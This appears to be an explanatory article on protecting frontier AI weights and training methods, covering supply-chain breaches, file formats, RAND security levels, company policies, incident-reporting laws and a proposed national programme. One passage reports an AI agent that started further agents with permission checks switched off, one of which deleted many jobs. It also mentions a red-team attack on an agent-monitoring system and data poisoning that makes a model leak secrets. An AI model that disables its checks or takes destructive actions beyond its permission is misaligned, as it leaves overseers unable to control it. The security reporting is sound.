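A valid signature also doesn't prove that the key's owner approved what was signed. In March Dholakia and Jaff planned to sign LiteLLM's releases, so that users could detect a fake even if a thief had the credentials for PyPI. The October attacker instead took over the official build system and, by Wang's account, used it to build and sign the malicious release. The group that stole Microsoft's signing key likewise forged tokens that passed the signature check.

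An AI company therefore has to guard its signing key almost as carefully as its weights, and limit who can change the system that signs with it. Even then, signing protects only against alteration and doesn't make a stolen model any harder to read or run.

### File formats that can run code

Some model files, including those that Microsoft's researchers shared, can run code as soon as a program opens them. Developers write most AI software in Python, which traditionally saves objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file. An attacker can include instructions that have nothing to do with the model.

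Hugging Face's safetensors format leaves out the instructions. A file begins with a short description of each table of weights (its name, its dimensions and the type of number it contains), and the rest is the numbers themselves, which the loading program only has to copy into memory. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, still opens pickle files, but since 2025 it has by default rejected most of the instructions they could contain.

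Safer formats do not remove every danger. The loading program can have a vulnerability, and some models come with separate code that users must run. A company that receives models from outside needs both signing and safe formats, because a signed pickle file can still run code and an unsigned safetensors file may not be the one its maker published. The company should convert old pickle files on an isolated computer, because the conversion may require opening them.

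### Settings, scans and expiring keys

Administrators often change cloud settings by clicking through a web page, which leaves colleagues little to review. The alternative, called configuration as code, is to write the settings in a text file:

- An administrator proposes a change to the file, and a colleague reviews it.
- An automatic check rejects forbidden settings, such as a rule that lets everyone read a storage bucket.
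- After approval, software applies the change. It can also compare the live settings with the file regularly and report any differences.

This would probably have caught the hurried administrator who entered the symbol for "everyone", but it also makes the file sensitive. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a configuration file that contained a key, so companies have to keep credentials in a separate system and let the file refer to them only by name. Anyone who can bypass the review controls everything the file controls, as the attacker did after switching off the restrictions on LiteLLM's release repository.

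Blocking public access by default protects storage that nobody remembered to configure. Continuous scanning can find remaining problems, such as open buckets, exposed keys and unused permissions, but someone has to act on the warnings. Microsoft dismissed a warning about a link that exposed 38 terabytes of data, and LiteLLM's staff knew about their exposed key but didn't cancel it. A company could cancel exposed keys automatically, though this could interrupt services that depend on them.

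Expiring credentials stop working without anyone having to revoke them. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working on August 25, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. Expiry does much less against an attacker who acts quickly. The October attacker tried stolen credentials within hours, so a key that expired after a day could still have worked.

There is little public evidence that these measures reduce exposures. The cases show that each measure could have stopped a particular incident, but not that companies using them leak less. A natural test would be to compare the number of open buckets before and after Amazon changed its default in 2023, but no published study seems to have done this. A comparison between companies would be harder to interpret, since those that review their settings probably take more care in other ways too. LiteLLM's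 experience is a reason to expect only modest benefits. It improved its build system after the first attack, but the second came through an experimental tool that still held a powerful, long-lived token.

### What Mercor knew about its customers

The Mercor breach worried AI companies because several competitors had used the same supplier. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which drew on Wired's reporting, the breach may have exposed the companies' data selection methods, labeling instructions and training strategies.

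The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. If that is right, most of the stolen data concerned Mercor's workers. But file size is a poor measure of what AI companies lost, because a document explaining how to grade a model's answers takes up almost no space. According to Nolan, the samples Lapsus$ published included what seemed to be workplace chat messages and internal tickets.

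Mercor's account is more reassuring. Mercor (2026) states that it investigated with Mandiant and other outside experts. It found that the breach affected sensitive information about only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. A lawsuit puts the number of people at more than 40,000. Both can be true, since 40,000 is 0.8 percent of five million. Mercor also said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. But not all customers do, and Mercor gave each customer its detailed findings privately, so outsiders can't tell which training methods leaked, if any did.

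Meta suspended its work with Mercor and later ended it, while OpenAI, another customer, investigated without pausing its projects. Meta may have learned of a serious loss, or it may have been more cautious.

Mercor's explanation suggests that a company can protect itself by leaving fewer files with its contractors. But contractors then need accounts on the company's systems, and outsiders reached Claude Mythos partly through a contractor's legitimate access. Accounts are still safer than files because the company can cancel them.

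When many companies use the same supplier, they also concentrate the risk. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that the three companies' security incidents in the summer of 2026 involved the same testing firm. That doesn't show the firm caused the incidents, but a mistake in its methods could affect all its customers. Specialists are scarce, so AI companies can't easily each hire a different one.

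### Ideas that fit in a conversation

RAND's July 2026 report is about training methods of the kind Mercor may have exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "algorithmic insights" as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights include ways to select training data, improve a model after its main training, and run it more cheaply.

These ideas are valuable because they replace computing power. The report cites research that found the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that once took 8,000 chips would take 1,000 two years later. A state that can't buy enough chips could partly make up for the shortage by stealing methods. A good method can also stay useful after a stolen model is out of date, because it can improve every model its new owner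 trains.

A limit on outbound data does little to protect ideas. Under a limit of half a gigabyte a day, a thief could send two pages of text, about five kilobytes, 100,000 times a day, or could memorize them and send nothing. The report found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

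Access to training methods is also harder to restrict than access to weights, because an engineer generally can't apply a method without knowing it, while a company can let staff use a model without reading its weights. The method ends up in code, documents, chat messages, slides and several people's memories, and each needs its own protection. Outsiders can sometimes work it out from the finished product too.

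The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's list for weights, which had 38. The six additions are:

- drawing ideas out of employees in conversation;
- risks from former employees;
- surveillance from outside the company;
- surveillance from inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives away secrets.

Five of the six involve people or observation. The experts considered the most serious category to be human intelligence, such as bribery, planted job candidates and careless conversation. Former employees still remember what they learned after the company cancels their passwords.

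The five insight security levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, a programme against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and what researchers discuss.

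The main principle throughout is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. The CIA's Task Force recommended much the same after Vault 7. Compartmentalization limits what one careless or dishonest person can reveal, but it also keeps researchers from combining ideas or noticing one another's mistakes. AI tools can undermine it, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may expose one team's secrets to another.

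Strict secrecy makes most sense for an idea that is powerful, hard for outsiders to infer and unlikely to occur to anyone else soon. RAND takes no position on which ideas qualify, and notes that sharing some ideas advances science and useful applications. A company could reasonably choose security level 4 for its weights and security level 2 for its ideas.

The levels are based on the judgment of 20 experts, half of whom took part without attending the workshop. They rated each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. The report is therefore a useful list of ways to lose an idea, but it doesn't measure how often companies lose one, and a competitor who learned a method in conversation would leave no log to examine.

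## How well frontier models are protected now, and what stands in the way

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal groups and insiders. If that is right, neither company can reliably keep its weights from a capable state. Anthropic objects to how the reviewers reached the rating, but it didn't claim in its August risk report that it could stop such an attacker.

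### The rating and Anthropic's objection

The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

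Anthropic told the Financial Times that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because RAND's scale depends on details such as who can copy the weights, how much data can leave and how many independent layers an attacker has to break. A reviewer without access has to infer most of these details.

But a reviewer who can't see inside a company can miss its weaknesses as well as its controls, so its true level of security could be lower than its rating. Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents on its own network. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarizing the company's full report. Anthropic has since patched some of them.

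Whether a developer meets SL3 or falls slightly short matters against criminals and insiders but hardly matters against states, because SL4 is the first level that should stop states' ordinary operations. Anthropic agrees with its critics on that point. In its August report, it still puts sophisticated insiders and states with chains of new zero-days out of scope, and adds that no frontier developer is currently secure against them. Anthropic knows its own systems but has no obvious way to know how well its competitors protect theirs.

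The public version of the August report names ten controls, including the outbound limit and two-party approval. Anthropic removed caveats about six of them without saying which, so readers can't tell whether the outbound limit is one of the weaker ones.

Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder. It rents computing power from a growing number of providers, whose security varies. As models improve, attackers benefit faster than defenders. When the company restricts easier ways to get at a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities or making distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

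### An insider that nobody logged

In one incident in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent with an insider's access an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Anthropic had not been logging that employee's use of AI and found out only because the jobs were gone.

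Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record. The CIA similarly couldn't measure what Schulte had taken in the Vault 7 leak because its logs were poor. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping their checks. But as of the August report, its monitoring did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines.

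As far as is known, the agent did not take any weights. But a company that counts the employees who can access its weights now also has to count the agents those employees can start.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, separates what the company promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promises refer to ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard, which differs from RAND's SL3.

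| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
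| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete ambitious security research projects, and keep central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April 2026. It has not promised to reach SL4 by any date, and says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. If one developer paused development to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

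For theft, this argument is strong when several companies have similar models. A state that can't get into Anthropic could steal an equally good model from a competitor, so Anthropic's security would make the world little safer. The argument is weak when one company is clearly ahead, because no other company's model is worth as much to a thief. The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

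The critic thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a promise to make a good argument means little when the company decides which arguments are good. This criticism applies more to the SL4 recommendation than to the ASL-3 promise, which at least sets a minimum that an outside reviewer could test.

The other companies' frameworks are harder to compare because they use different measures. Nevo examined two that were current in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned on SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level should stop opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In its own 2025 framework, xAI aimed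 to stop motivated non-state attackers. Meta promised to prevent theft of a high-risk model as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so cost could limit the protection.

Year-old promises are weak evidence of present practice. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Companies have also taken steps that go beyond these documents, many aimed at spies who come in person. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on another Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

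In a filing before its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join the company.

### Who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company's policy requires a full outside review only when both a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge the company's conclusions. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

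Anthropic's policy says that a reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers can't have close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers also need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but that is a different skill from breaking into a network. Anthropic can give different sections to different specialists, so it could send the part on weights to professional security testers, but the policy doesn't require it to. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, and expressly leaves out whether they worked.

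A company that assesses itself can overlook whole parts of its business. In February 2026 Anthropic rated some of its models' risks as very low. In August it raised that rating to low, explaining that its first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April revealed another failure there. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

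This may be the episode Bloomberg reported in April, since the month, the two weeks and the route through a supplier all match. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside message, as is common in this field, and cut it off within 90 minutes. Nobody reached the weights.

### What the law requires after a theft

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a level of security they have to reach. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. However, unauthorized copying of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury.

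That condition excludes the theft a state would most want to carry out, in which it copies the model and uses it in secret. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its forum, and a company that lost weights without visible harm could also stay silent under this part of California's law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Legislators revised the act to follow California's closely, so it probably has the same gap. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

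The European Union's code of practice deals with theft more directly. A company that signs it agrees to tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The code gives the copying of weights as an example, and the duty to report applies even if nobody has been hurt. The code also expects companies to protect their models from insiders and from outside attackers who don't work for a state. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the AI Act behind the code also binds companies that don't sign.

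In a policy proposal from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights out of the developer's systems, even if no one is injured. Legislators could close the gap by adopting that definition. A company can't report a theft it never notices, so a duty to report is most useful when paired with a duty to keep the logs that would reveal one.

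The White House has relied on voluntary agreements, which don't legally require companies to report anything. According to Reuters, it announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should measure. If the auditors get the access that RAND lacked, they could resolve much of the dispute over SL3. The companies could publish a security level without revealing which controls are weak.

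### The case for a national programme

Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies won't reach SL5 on their own, for two reasons. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't.

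Some rough arithmetic supports the first reason. Suppose a company is four months ahead of the best free models, and each year has a 5 percent chance of a theft that wipes out its lead. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 months of lead a year. Security measures that slowed its research by 1.7 percent would also set it back about 0.2 months a year (0.017 × 12). A 10 percent slowdown would set it back 1.2 months, six times the expected loss from theft. The 5 percent is invented, and a thief who stayed in the network would do more damage than this. Still, a company that counted only its own lead would accept very little delay for security, so the argument for SL5 has to rest mainly on what a thief could do to other people.

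Nevo therefore proposes that the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years. Among its parts:

- The NSA and CISA would help companies audit the software their AI systems depend on, which can run to billions of lines of code.
- Government laboratories would share technology that protects chips from tampering, some of which the government has so far kept to itself.
- Federal agencies would develop vetting for staff with access to sensitive systems, with the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.
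- The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins and the credentials of a supposed rogue employee.
- The government would build an extremely secure data centre, beginning with small pilots that can run models but not train them.

The aim is to have SL5 available before anyone needs it. Nevo calls this "optionality" and argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI research, because nobody has to use them. If a company discovered after training that a model was critical to national security, it could move the model into one of the pilot facilities.

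Two former officials quoted by the Financial Times also want the government to do more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen would give the companies access to specialist expertise and classified threat assessments. Both would cost far less than a new data centre, and a company can use a warning about a particular hacking group the day it arrives.

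Every site that a company builds to ordinary standards makes a later move to SL5 more expensive. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study that found the leading data centres open to theft and sabotage. Edouard Harris, who worked on the study, warned that companies might end up with dozens of sites they could never adapt to the necessary level of security.

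### Delay, money and the limits of isolation

Rosen acknowledges that better security could slow the development of models, because companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. A slowdown in one country also helps competitors elsewhere, including the state that the measures are supposed to keep out. If a company worked at three-quarters of its normal speed for a year, it would lose three months of progress, which is most of the current lead over free models and much of what makes its weights worth stealing.

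That objection applies to using SL5 daily. Nevo's idea of keeping SL5 as an option answers it, but only for some parts of the plan, such as software, which costs little to keep idle. An idle data centre full of AI chips is expensive, and the chips go out of date.

Nevo estimates that the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND's most demanding class of attack costs up to $1 billion, a thirtieth of the price of a $30 billion facility. This ratio overstates the defender's disadvantage, because one facility could withstand many attacks over several years, and a large part of the money would buy chips and electricity that AI companies need anyway. Nevo doesn't estimate the extra cost of security, so nobody can tell whether SL5 adds 10 percent to the price of a data centre or doubles it.

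Some of the experts RAND consulted doubted that any system, at any cost, would seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an operation. Each additional person or program a system serves adds ways into it, which is why the draft SL5 standard allows no publicly accessible network. A national programme would therefore do more to protect models that companies keep for internal use than models they sell.

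Even an imperfect SL5 would be worth having for internal models if it made a theft take years instead of months. It would also force a state to use rare zero-days and trained people on one target, so the state would have to choose which models it wants most.

### Would the government keep the weights safer?

Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the large facilities and run them through partnerships, much as it does its national laboratories. The obvious way to judge this plan is by the government's record of keeping secrets. The NSA and the CIA both lost their hacking tools despite having clearances, guards and secrecy laws.

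Clearances did not stop Martin, Pho or Schulte, who all had them. Secrecy laws allowed courts to punish the three men afterwards but did not bring anything back. Guards either did not search for what Martin carried out over almost two decades or did not find it. The CIA's development network lacked more ordinary protections: individual passwords, limits on who could copy the archives, and logs that someone examined. A company can install all of those without the government's help. Government custody would therefore differ from a company's in its clearances, secrecy laws and guards, which have the poorest record in these cases.

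The record doesn't show that a government facility would fail, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many secrets they protected. A new, single-purpose facility could also be strict from the start about the rules that the CIA waived for its developers.

Accountability is a bigger worry. The NSA reported that it had finished some measures against insiders, but inspectors then found that those measures were not working. The CIA's account of its own failures became public only through a trial and a senator's request. A classified facility for AI models could go wrong in the same way for years. Outside researchers, journalists and customers raised most of the known alarms about leaked tools and exposed cloud data, and few of them could see into such a facility. But they can't see into a company's weight storage today either, so the weights themselves would lose less scrutiny than it first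 appears.

The NSA would also have a conflict of interest as an auditor. A serious flaw it found in AI companies' software would probably also exist on computers the agency wants to spy on. The NSA kept the EternalBlue flaw secret for years. Nevo wants companies to fix critical problems quickly after each test attack, but that works only if the testers report everything they find. Requiring auditors to report every flaw straight to the vendor would remove the conflict, but it would somewhat hinder the agency's intelligence work.

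The agencies sometimes choose to warn. Faisal reports that on December 2 the NSA announced that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and communications. The NSA could have kept quiet and tried to exploit them. Such discoveries also give the companies more to protect, because one may fit in a few pages that a thief could take without touching the weights.

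Personal ties between the companies and the agencies are already close. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, is on a council that advises Anthropic on national security. People like them know how state hackers work, and few others at an AI company do. They may also be reluctant to refuse requests from their former agencies. An agency with custody of a model would have less need to ask because, like a thief, it could run the model without the company's safeguards or logs.

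The state can help a company protect its model weights without taking custody of them. Test attacks, threat intelligence and protected chips would all make the company more secure, and none of them requires handing over a copy of the weights. The case for state custody depends on the need for a secure building, which may be too expensive for any one company. Even then, the government could pay for the building and let the developer control access to the weights, provided that an independent inspector could examine both parties.
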